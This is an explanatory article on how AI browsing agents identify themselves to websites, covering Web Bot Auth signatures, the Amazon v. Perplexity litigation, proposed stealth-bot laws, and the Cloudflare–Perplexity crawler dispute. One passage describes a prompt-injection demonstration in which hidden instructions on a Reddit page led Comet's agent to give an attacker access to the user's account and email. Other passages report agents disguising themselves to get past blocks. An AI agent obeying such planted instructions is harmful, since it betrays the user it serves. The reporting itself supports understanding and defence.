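
But any program can copy such a name, and many agents don't send one. In August 2025 Willison found that the user-agent string in a request from ChatGPT Agent identified it as Chrome. This need not be deceptive. Meunier and Major explain that an agent built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

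IP addresses are harder to fake because a website sends its reply to the visitor's address. A program that used someone else's address would never receive the page it requested. OpenAI publishes a list of addresses for each of its four bots. If a visitor calls itself ChatGPT-User but its address isn't on that bot's list, the website can treat it as an impostor.

Identifying a bot by its IP address is difficult partly because AI companies often rent their addresses. Anthropic has three bots: ClaudeBot collects training data, Claude-User opens pages for people using Claude, and Claude-SearchBot improves search results. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the addresses on Anthropic's list belong to Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and that the list doesn't show which bot uses which address. A site therefore can't use addresses to block only ClaudeBot. Anthropic also warns that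 blocking its addresses can stop its bots from reading robots.txt, the file that contains a website's rules for bots.

A company could buy its own block of addresses instead. Meunier and Major describe this as expensive and slow, and the block may already have a bad reputation because of its previous users.

Neither method identifies a sender that chooses not to declare itself. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused Perplexity of running crawlers besides its declared ones. Cloudflare, which sells bot protection, recognized them using network signals and machine learning. Cryptographic signatures would not have solved this problem either, since an operator that wants to hide its crawler could leave the requests unsigned.

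### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth lets a website recognize an agent by a cryptographic key, whatever IP address it uses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. The current draft, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, became a working-group document on 1 September 2026 and could still change.

The process has four steps:

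1. The company that runs the agent creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a standard location on its website.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, its software signs parts of the request and adds three headers.
3. The booking site reads the company's web address from one of these headers and fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
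4. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that it has not expired.

The company and the booking site need no earlier contact. Here is an invented request that follows the draft, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened:

```
GET /search?to=Oslo HTTP/1.1
Host: booking.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1796126400;expires=1796126700;keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
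Signature: sig1=:c2lnbmVk...:
```

- The `GET` line asks for the page at /search. The text after the question mark asks for flights to Oslo.
- `Host` names the website that the request is for.
- `Signature-Agent` gives the web address where the agent's company publishes its keys. The label "sig1" connects this line to the next two, because a request can carry more than one signature.
- `Signature-Input` lists what the signature covers: the method (GET), the website's name, the path (/search) and the `Signature-Agent` address. It then gives two times, in seconds since the start of 1970. The agent signed this request at noon UTC on 1 December 2026, and the signature expires five minutes later. The `keyid` picks out one key from the directory, and the `tag` distinguishes Web Bot Auth from other uses of signatures.
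- `Signature` contains the signature itself.

To make the signature, the agent's software writes the covered items on separate lines, adds the details from `Signature-Input`, and signs the resulting text. The booking site rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. The check fails if even one character differs.

A website can easily get the signature check wrong. SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace, built its own check for ChatGPT Agent's signatures and listed mistakes to avoid, including treating search terms as part of the path, adding a second pair of quotation marks around the agent's address, and assuming that the items the signature covers always come in the same order. SeatGeek's engineers found such mistakes by running real ChatGPT Agent requests through Cloudflare's published code and comparing the results.

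### What a valid signature proves

A successful check shows the booking site that somebody who holds a key published at agent.example signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't identify the signer or establish whether the agent is benign or authorized.

Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. A scraper could use a domain that looks like OpenAI's and sign every request correctly, so the booking site has to know which domain OpenAI really uses. If the site blocks the scraper, the scraper's owner can register another domain. Meunier and Major accept this limitation because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognize their software from one visit to the next. A site can give such an agent a higher rate limit, for instance, or look up everything the agent did last month.

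A website that checks signatures carelessly can also blame the wrong company. Suppose a rogue agent signs with its own key but puts OpenAI's address in the `Signature-Agent` header. If the booking site has dealt with this agent before and stores keys only by `keyid`, it will find the rogue agent's key, confirm the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI could not notice, because the site never contacted OpenAI's key directory. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the key and the address together.

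The signature may also leave out the most important details of a booking, such as the passengers' names and the number of tickets. When an agent submits a form, these usually travel in the body of the request, which none of the standard signed items covers. An agent can add a hash of the body and sign that too, but the draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Without the hash, the signature shows that the agent sent a request to the booking page, but not how many tickets it ordered.

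It can also be unclear who runs an agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a user asking an agent to book a flight, and notes that such agents sometimes run in remote browsers supplied by companies such as Browserbase. At least three parties may then be involved: the user, the agent's developer and the company hosting the browser. Cloudflare has a separate category, "signed agents", for agents that users direct and whose hosting platforms sign the requests.

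Developers can run agents in AgentCore Browser, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that can sign the agents' requests. AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* explains that AWS plans to give each customer its own key only once the protocol is final. Until then, a website that wants to admit one developer's shopping assistant and block another's can't rely on the signature to tell them apart.

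In the IETF draft's partial solution, the agent and the remote browser each sign the request. The browser's signature can cover the agent's, which is evidence that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed. That evidence does not prove that the agent's developer, let alone the user, authorized the browser to act. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a future specification.

### Copied requests and stolen keys

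Somebody who obtains a signed request, perhaps from a badly protected server log, could impersonate the agent by sending the request again, which is called a replay. A replay works only on the same website, because the signature covers the website's name. A malicious site therefore can't use the signatures it receives to impersonate the agent elsewhere.

The damage a replay can do depends on what else the signature covers. The draft requires it to cover only the website's name and the `Signature-Agent` address. A thief could use a copy of such a signature for any page and any action on the site until it expired, and the draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours. The signature in the example works for only five minutes and only for reading the search page, though a thief could change Oslo to another city because the signature covers the page's path but not the search terms.

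In the request that Willison examined, the signature also covered the method and path, and it was valid for an hour. The request included a nonce, a code meant to be used once. A website that remembers recent nonces can reject the second copy of a request. The draft doesn't require nonces, and a website with many servers needs to share the list of used nonces among them for this to work.

A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign new requests. The company can publish a replacement key and remove the old one from its directory. Its web address stays the same, so websites still recognize the agent. Companies can also change keys routinely by publishing the new key alongside the old one for a while.

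A company cannot cancel a stolen key immediately, because each website keeps a copy of the directory and accepts the old key until it fetches a new copy. The sample directory in the draft lets websites keep their copies for a day, so a thief could impersonate the agent for up to a day after the company removed the key. Shorter periods would reduce this risk but increase traffic.

If a key is stolen, the company has to publish a directory that no longer includes it. Taking the whole directory offline would not help, because the draft tells websites not to discard a stored key just because they can't reach the directory. Otherwise, a technical fault at the company would make its agent unrecognizable everywhere.

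### Requests without a signature

Meunier and Major state that a website learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. The sender could be a person, an agent whose developer has never heard of Web Bot Auth, or a scraper trying to hide. The draft lets each website decide how to treat these visitors, but gives no grounds for treating them worse.

They also advise websites to distinguish an invalid signature from one they could not check. For example, if the company's server is down, the booking site should use its usual methods without trusting the agent or treating it as a fraud.

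A website can ask for a signature by refusing a request and including a header that specifies what to sign. An agent that supports the protocol can then sign and try again. The booking site could do this on a page intended only for software, but not on its ordinary search page, because people's browsers could not provide the signature and the site would turn them away.

The rule about unsigned requests makes sense while few agents sign. If nearly every honest agent on a cloud server signed its requests, a clearly automated but unsigned visitor from a cloud server would be more suspicious than it is today. This would not apply to visitors on home connections, where many agents have no means of signing.

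### Agents on servers and agents in the user's browser

A provider can easily sign the traffic of an agent that runs on its own servers, because the private key never has to leave them. Such agents are often recognizable even without a signature. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always reported a combination that few home computers would have, 13 processor cores and a single installed font (Calibri), whichever operating system it claimed to use.

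Agents that run on the user's own computer report that computer's details instead. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome could not be told apart by these details when they ran on the researchers' Mac. A classifier that used only such details, not typing or mouse movements, reached an F1 score of about 0.82 across the seven agents and the human participants. Even that score may be too high, because the participants used their own computers, and an agent running on a participant's laptop would probably have looked more like that participant.

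Signing is also harder for agents that run on the user's own computer, because the key would be stored there too. If every copy of Comet contained the same private key, somebody could extract it and sign anything in Perplexity's name. If each copy had its own key, websites could use the key to track that user from visit to visit. The IETF draft warns against keys tied to individuals for this reason.

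The provider could keep the key on its own servers and sign each request from there. This would slow the agent down, but the loss of privacy might be small, since such agents commonly send the contents of pages to the provider's AI model anyway. Users could still try to get signatures for other programs, such as scrapers, but the provider would know which account had asked and could cut it off.

Signatures would also help with a problem unique to these agents, which may take turns with their users in the same browser, with the same login. If the agent searches for flights and its user then types in the card number, the two look like one visitor to the booking site. If the provider signed only the agent's requests, the site could tell which steps the agent took.

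### Which agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Seven published both a stable user-agent string and the IP addresses they use. Six explicitly used Chrome-like strings and home or local addresses, so that their traffic resembled a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the 30, the Index found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

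The researchers did not test the agents, so some may identify themselves even though their developers don't document it. Many of the 30 agents are business tools that seldom visit other companies' websites directly. The figures are for the end of 2025, and several companies have made changes since.

The largest of these is Google. The company introduced the name Google-Agent and published the matching IP addresses in March 2026, then added instructions for checking signatures in May, according to its *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, and recommends that websites keep checking names and IP addresses as well. A site that accepted only signed requests would turn away some genuine ones from Google.

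OpenAI also signs requests from a newer product, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the browser runs on OpenAI's servers and signs as chatgpt.com. At launch it could not log in to websites or make payments, so it could search the booking site for flights but not buy a ticket.

AWS lets customers decide whether their agents sign. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* announced the feature in October 2025, and AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* describes it as a setting that developers turn on or off. AWS promotes signing as a way to encounter fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This gives developers a practical reason to sign, as long as websites treat signed agents better.

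| Company | Agent or bot | What a website can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | Signature |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User and three crawlers | Name and IP address |
| OpenAI | Atlas | No signature as of May 2026 |
| Google | Google-Agent | Name and IP address, and a signature on some requests |
| Amazon | AgentCore Browser | Signature, if the customer turns it on |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot | Name and IP address |
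| Anthropic | Browsers that Anthropic hosts for Claude | A separate identity, Claude-Agent |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Name |
| Perplexity | Comet | No signature as of May 2026 |
| Browser Use and Skyvern | Open-source agents | No signature as of May 2026 |

The entries for Atlas, Comet and the open-source agents come from Wang and colleagues, and the others come mainly from the companies' documentation. Some smaller companies have also adopted signatures. Browserbase offers them in beta and tells customers that a valid signature doesn't entitle them to enter a website. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent* lists a key directory for the start-up AGI, Inc.'s assistant, which can make purchases.

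Directories like Cloudflare's can be hard to interpret. Cloudflare's entry for Perplexity-User gives an address for signing keys, but the name of the file there suggests a list of IP addresses, so the entry is weak evidence that Perplexity signs anything.

Most websites will probably not check signatures themselves. OpenAI reports that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host many websites, verify its signatures automatically. This makes adoption much easier for websites but gives those companies considerable influence over which agents websites recognize.

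An agent can in principle show who runs it with only a domain and a key, but Cloudflare asks developers to submit their key directory through a form and wait for approval before it verifies their agents' requests. AWS advertises that its customers don't have to register with several companies like Cloudflare, which suggests that registration is a burden for developers who work alone.

Cloudflare's instructions also still refer to an older version of the protocol. OpenAI's `Signature-Agent` header seems to follow an older version too, because it gives the address without a label such as "sig1". The current draft requires agents to include the label, and it allows but does not require websites to accept the older form. A website that accepts only the new format could fail to recognize one of the best-known agents that sign their requests.

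### Staying within a limit without giving a name

If the booking site mainly needs to stop one visitor from holding hundreds of seats, proof that the visitor has stayed within a limit would be enough, and the site would not need to know whose agent is visiting. Anonymous credentials could provide this proof. They would suit agents in people's own browsers especially well, because the user would not need a key that websites could track.

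In the simplest version, an issuer that already knows its users, such as an AI provider with paying customers, gives each account 100 digital tokens a day. The user's agent submits one with each search or booking. The booking site can check that the token is genuine and unused, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell whose it was.

Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s, make this possible by letting the issuer sign a token without seeing its serial number. In a toy example where every result is the remainder after division by 33, the issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3.

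1. The agent's software picks a serial number, 4, and a random number, 2. It hides the serial number by computing 4 × 2³ = 32, and sends 32 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs it by computing 32⁷, which leaves the remainder 32, and sends that back.
3. The software divides by its random number, 2, and gets 16. This is the issuer's signature on 4, although the issuer never saw the 4.
4. The agent gives the booking site both numbers. The site computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves the remainder 4. This matches the serial number, so the token is genuine.

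The site then records the serial number and refuses any token that repeats it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the issuer's private key or try every possible serial number.

Single-use tokens limit a visitor's total activity, but the visitor could still use all 100 on the same website. A more advanced credential could set a limit for each site. For each visit, the agent's software would compute a new code from a secret in the credential, the site's name, and a counter that runs from 1 to, say, 20. It would also prove, without revealing the secret, that it had computed the code this way. On the 21st visit it would have to reuse a code, and the site would detect the repeat.

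In 2024, the IETF published Privacy Pass, a standard for basic tokens. Credentials with a per-site limit were still in draft in 2025. Web Bot Auth includes neither, because Meunier and Major put anonymous authentication outside the scope of their protocol and advise against using it for agents that are meant to stay anonymous.

Anonymous credentials also have drawbacks for websites. They work only if the issuer stops people from opening many accounts, and users could sell tokens they don't need. The booking site would have to decide which issuers to trust. If an agent misused its tokens, the site could not block that agent's next visit, because nothing would connect the two visits. It also could not tell the provider which customer was responsible.

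## Must an AI agent tell a website that it is an AI agent?

No US federal law specifically requires an AI agent to identify itself to a website, and the EU's AI Act requires disclosure to people but not to servers. A website can still require it in its terms of use, as Amazon has. The best-known attempt to enforce such a rule is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the AI agent in its Comet browser.

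### Amazon's complaint about Comet

The Assistant, the AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, can use a customer's Amazon account to compare and buy products. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's side of the dispute. In late 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for its users through a few Amazon accounts of its own. It agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had a deal. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the store, presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version that got past the block.

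Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of deliberately configuring Comet to hide the agent's activity, and that Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" meant to block innovation.

The Chrome name alone is weak evidence of deception, because some websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognize. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, points out that Chrome's string also contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", and that the browsers Vivaldi and Brave often use Chrome's string. But compatibility would not explain an update designed to get past a block, so if Amazon's account of those 24 hours is right, it is much stronger evidence that Perplexity was hiding the agent.

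### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

In March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), explains that an agent may break the law by entering a user's account when the website prohibits it, even with the user's permission. According to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), the order never took effect because judges put it on hold during the appeal. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, cancelled the order.

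The appeal turned on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the judges understood the agent to work:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something.
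2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page that the browser is showing and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser on the user's computer follows the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court read the CFAA as applying to a person who accesses a computer. It considered the Assistant a tool, so the person accessing Amazon was the shopper. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

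The judges were also concerned that, under Amazon's theory, shoppers who used an agent might have committed a crime punishable by prison under the CFAA. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in favor of the accused.

Amazon's lawyer argued at the hearing that the Assistant stops working without its connection to Perplexity, so the shopper cannot be the only one accessing the store. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could have put a smaller AI model on the user's computer instead, and that Amazon would have objected about as much. But it also warns that a developer could send the browser commands that no user had asked for. That traffic would still come from the user's computer, so the source of traffic does not always show who is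 responsible.

The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether presenting the agent as Chrome was wrong. The ruling therefore does not establish a right to conceal an agent.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw). It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' control over AI agents that enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

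### What the ruling leaves open

The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to the facts it had about Comet. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as interfering with someone's property. The case continues in the district court. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had yet ruled on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. Courts elsewhere in the country could disagree.

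A company that runs its agent on its own servers might lose a similar case. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) cautions that a different technical design could lead to a different result. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit had earlier held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. The judges in the Comet case distinguished that decision because Comet's users reach Amazon through their own computers. ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI would find it harder to rely on that distinction. Agents that run on providers' servers, which websites can recognize most easily, may therefore face more legal risk than agents that run in people's own browsers.

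Amazon could also rely on contract law. The court said in a footnote that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* had argued that the CFAA was never designed for broken contractual promises, which suggests that contract law is the better fit. However, it was shoppers who agreed to Amazon's terms, and few companies want to sue their customers. To hold Perplexity responsible, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the terms, or use another theory, such as that Perplexity had induced customers to break them.

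On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. The Next Web's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse and accuses Perplexity of misleading a court* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted. If the allegation is true, the outcome could change, because the ruling depended heavily on how the judges thought Comet worked.

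In an older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a website beat a software company on several legal theories. The law professor Eric Goldman recalls the case in comments attached to McCarthy's article. As he understands it, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to get scarce tickets, and it helped them avoid being blocked by relaying their requests through many IP addresses. A booking site that loses its seats to large numbers of agents might have a similar claim against the agents' developer if the developer helped them avoid detection.

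### A federal bill against stealth bots

In July 2026, Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (H.R. 9915) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would make some undisclosed agent traffic illegal. It defines a bot as software that accesses a website or other internet source, expressly including AI agents, and a "stealth bot" as a bot that does not disclose its identity and purpose beforehand. To avoid being classed as a stealth bot, a bot must have a valid and accurate user-agent string and state its specific purpose in a format that the website's operator can read. The stated purpose must include any planned use of the page's content, such as training an AI model.

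The bill would not ban every undisclosed visit. It contains two prohibitions:

- Nobody may deploy or direct a stealth bot when harm to a website's technical or commercial operation, or a burden on it, is reasonably likely to result.
- Nobody may intentionally disguise a bot as a human user in connection with a generative AI model or service.

"Commercial operation" could cover more than the load on a site's servers. A shopping agent that ignores sponsored products puts almost no load on Amazon's servers, but it could reduce Amazon's advertising income. The definition of a bot is also broad enough to include an ordinary browser, because it covers any "client" or "user agent" that accesses a website. Under a literal reading, a browser that blocks advertisements and presents itself as Chrome could be a stealth bot that burdens a site's commercial operation. A court might well reject that reading,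 but the bill would not let its enforcer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), settle the question by regulation.

The duty would fall on anyone who deploys a stealth bot, directs it or causes someone to deploy it. If a shopper tells Comet to buy a kettle, the shopper is arguably directing the bot, and Perplexity is arguably causing its deployment. Only Perplexity can easily change how Comet identifies itself. The bill does not separately require developers to build agents that identify themselves, nor does it exempt users who don't know what their agent's user-agent string contains.

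The maximum penalty is $53,000 per violation. The bill does not specify whether a violation is one request, one visit or a whole campaign. If each visit counted as a violation, 1,000 visits could cost up to $53 million. The FTC and state officials could sue under the bill, but websites could not.

Even if H.R. 9915 became law, a scraper could falsely call itself ChatGPT-User. That would violate the bill's requirement for an accurate string, but a site that checked only the string would blame OpenAI. The bill would probably allow an agent to identify itself with a signed request in addition to the string, but does not require one. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

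### New York's bill for news websites

The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 8 May and referred to the Committee on Science and Technology, is narrower in that it protects only news sources. To qualify, a source must publish or update content at least monthly, have a process for correcting errors and reach at least 1,000 people a month in New York.

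The disclosure would be more detailed than under the federal bill. A crawler, which again includes an AI agent, would have to name the software, its version and the company behind it in the user-agent string. It would also have to disclose every purpose for which the content *could* be used. This is difficult for a general-purpose assistant, because a person who asks it to read an article may decide only afterwards whether they want a summary, a translation or help with homework.

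As in the federal bill, a violation requires more than failing to disclose. The operator must also deploy the crawler in a way that would harm or burden the news source's operation or cause it economic harm. The state's attorney general could seek up to $15,000 per day for each violation.

News companies could also ask a court to order an internet service provider to identify a suspected violator before anyone files a lawsuit. This could expose a company that scrapes a newspaper through home internet connections. But the bill's definition of an operator includes individuals, so a newspaper could use this power to seek the name of someone whose personal AI assistant had read its articles.

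### Duties to people

The EU and California already have disclosure rules that protect people who deal with bots. Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It protects an employee who answers an agent in a booking site's live chat, but it doesn't apply if the site's own chatbot answers.

California's older bot law, SB 1001, in effect since 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A seller's bot that pretends to be a customer might meet these conditions, but an agent that fills in a flight-booking form without disclosing that it is an AI rarely would.

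| Rule | Who must disclose | Who benefits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Conditions of Use | Agents in Amazon's store | Amazon | A contract binds only those who accept it |
| H.R. 9915, introduced July 2026 | Whoever deploys or directs the bot | Any website | Applies only if the bot is likely to burden the site or somebody disguises it as human |
| New York's bill, introduced May 2026 | The crawler's operator | News sources | Applies only if the crawler would burden or harm the news source |
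| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The AI system's provider | People who interact with the system | Does not cover machine-to-machine communication |
| California's bot law | Whoever uses the bot | People in California | Applies only to certain intentional deception |

### What websites could do with the information

A website that knows who is sending it traffic can ask the sender to slow down. This matters most for crawlers, which may fetch millions of pages and raise a small publisher's hosting costs, while a personal shopping agent may load only a few pages for one customer. A website can also limit requests from any visitor without knowing who it is. Server load is therefore a good reason to require identification from crawlers but a fairly weak one for personal agents.

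Fraud is a better reason for agents to identify themselves. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or picture and the AI model follows them as if they came from its user. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration in which a Comet user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page led the agent to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. If Amazon knew an agent was in control, it could ask the customer to confirm a new delivery address before sending a laptop there.

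Educated Guesswork doubts that this explains the lawsuit, because ordinary browsers also have serious security flaws and credit card fraud is easier. Disclosure could also help a dishonest website. For example, a hotel that wants agents to book its most expensive suite could show hidden instructions only to visitors that identify themselves as agents, so human customers would never see them and complain. Users would be best protected if the agent disclosed itself when it is about to pay on a site they trust, but neither bill makes this distinction.

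Websites also have obligations to advertisers. According to RetailWire, Amazon says in its complaint that its advertisers pay only for views by people, so it has to detect and exclude automated traffic before billing them. This would be easier if agents declared themselves. But Amazon would need to know only that the visitor was automated, so a simple label could be enough, without the name of the company behind the agent or the user's purpose. Publishers have more reason to ask about purpose, since many would treat an agent that reads one article for a subscriber differently from a crawler that collects articles to train an AI model.

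When an agent makes a mistake, identification could help a website find out why. A booking site can already see from a customer's login whose account bought 40 tickets instead of four. If its records also named the agent, the site could notice that 300 other customers had the same problem with the same agent, and contact the developer. Kaba's letter similarly argues that websites and agent providers cannot discuss how to improve customers' experience if the agents are hidden.

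### Does the user have a right to an unnamed tool?

The main objection in principle to requiring disclosure is that a browser acts on its user's behalf. People can block advertisements, enlarge text or have a screen reader read a page aloud without the website's permission. Educated Guesswork treats an AI agent as another such feature, and warns that if Amazon can use its terms to control agents, another site could use the same argument against browsers that block ads. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also welcomed the Ninth Circuit's conclusion that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

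One reply is that an agent can make choices that a screen reader does not, and its developer can change how it makes them through an update. Another is that a right to use a tool does not necessarily include a right to disguise it. A website could be required to serve customers even when it knows they are using Comet, but none of the rules in the table requires this. Once an agent identifies itself, its user may therefore need the website's permission to keep using it there.

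Labeling an agent could also affect its users' privacy, although a short label reveals little. "Comet Assistant" in a user-agent string would be the same for every user of that agent. A unique key for each person, or a detailed statement of purpose, would reveal much more. Some people may depend on an agent because a disability makes websites hard to use, and a label that singled out accessibility tools could reveal that disability. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by requiring agents to disclose the product's name and nothing about the user.

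In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute warned the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's position could deter journalism and research. For example, a reporter might use automated browsers to test whether a shop charges customers in poor neighborhoods more. If the reporter disclosed each browser's purpose, the shop could show it different prices. H.R. 9915 has no exception for such work. The reporter could argue that a few visits do not burden the site, but if the test uses a generative AI model, the ban on disguising a bot as a human applies regardless of the burden.

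### What happens to agents that identify themselves

The practical objection to disclosure is that websites will use it to block agents. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), Amazon told the court that a user-agent string identifying the Assistant would let Amazon block it. Perplexity therefore had good reason to expect that it would lose access to the store if it identified the Assistant honestly.

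Amazon has treated other companies' declared bots the same way. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot, two OpenAI bots that announce their names, to the bots it bars in its robots.txt file. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that this file is not legally binding, so such a rule works best against bots that obey it.

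In September 2026 Amazon also blocked Meta's new agent, Muse. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* explains that Muse runs on a cloud computer, with its own browser and a payment card generated for each purchase. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, while Meta said that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. But according to the Next Web, Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and blocked the agent after Meta declined. Naming Muse in the user-agent string would not have satisfied that request. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, although those companies have done more than most to make their agents recognizable.

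In other cases, identifying itself may help an agent. SeatGeek checks ChatGPT Agent's signatures, and Amazon's own cloud division promotes signing as a way for agents to meet fewer CAPTCHAs. But in the tests by Wang and colleagues, Manus was the only agent that Cloudflare completely blocked, probably because Manus identified itself.

These cases suggest that how a website treats declared agents depends on its business, though they are too few to show how websites treat such agents in general. A ticket seller may earn the same fee whether a person or an agent buys the ticket, while a shop that sells advertising can lose money when an agent browses in a person's place.

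Amazon's spokesperson reasonably replied that Muse is like a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A small shop might refuse agents because they often order the wrong size and return the goods. The comparison is weaker for a company of Amazon's size, because sellers and customers have fewer alternatives. If Amazon admitted its own shopping assistant and excluded its rivals', competition law would seem a better remedy than letting every agent hide. However, competition cases can take years, and a start-up may not be able to wait that long.

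### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

A similar argument broke out in August 2025 over reading web pages. Customers had complained to Cloudflare that Perplexity was still reading their pages even though they had blocked its declared bots. Cloudflare registered several new web domains that no search engine had listed, used robots.txt to tell all bots to stay away, and then asked Perplexity's AI search service about them. The service gave detailed answers about the pages' contents.

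Cloudflare said that when a website blocked Perplexity's declared bots, an undeclared one took over. It identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that the undeclared bot made three to six million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bots. When Cloudflare ran the same test with ChatGPT, OpenAI's bot read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

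Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken other companies' traffic for Perplexity's. It said that the millions of requests came from Browserbase, a remote browser service that Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer someone's question should not count as a crawler, because it is doing what the person would otherwise do.

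The test with new domains is good evidence that Perplexity's service obtained pages whose owner had excluded bots. It is much weaker evidence for the estimate of millions of requests, because it did not show who sent the rest of the traffic. It also doesn't settle whether the visits counted as crawling, since the service apparently fetched the pages after somebody asked about them. Signatures could have identified the requests Perplexity admitted to sending, but they could not have ruled out others.

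Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to detect the undeclared traffic. Cloudflare argues that its customers asked for this protection, and they can make their own exceptions. Still, one company's judgment about another could affect access to a very large number of websites. A disclosure law that relied on such companies to recognize honest agents would give them even more influence. An open signing standard limits that influence only for websites willing to check signatures themselves.

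### What each party stands to gain

Amazon's security concerns are plausible, but it also sells prominent places in its search results, which an agent can skip. Perplexity has accused Amazon of protecting this advertising business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). Kaba also objects in the letter that Comet "degrades the Amazon shopping experience", for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery, but shoppers who chose Comet may prefer to do without that experience.

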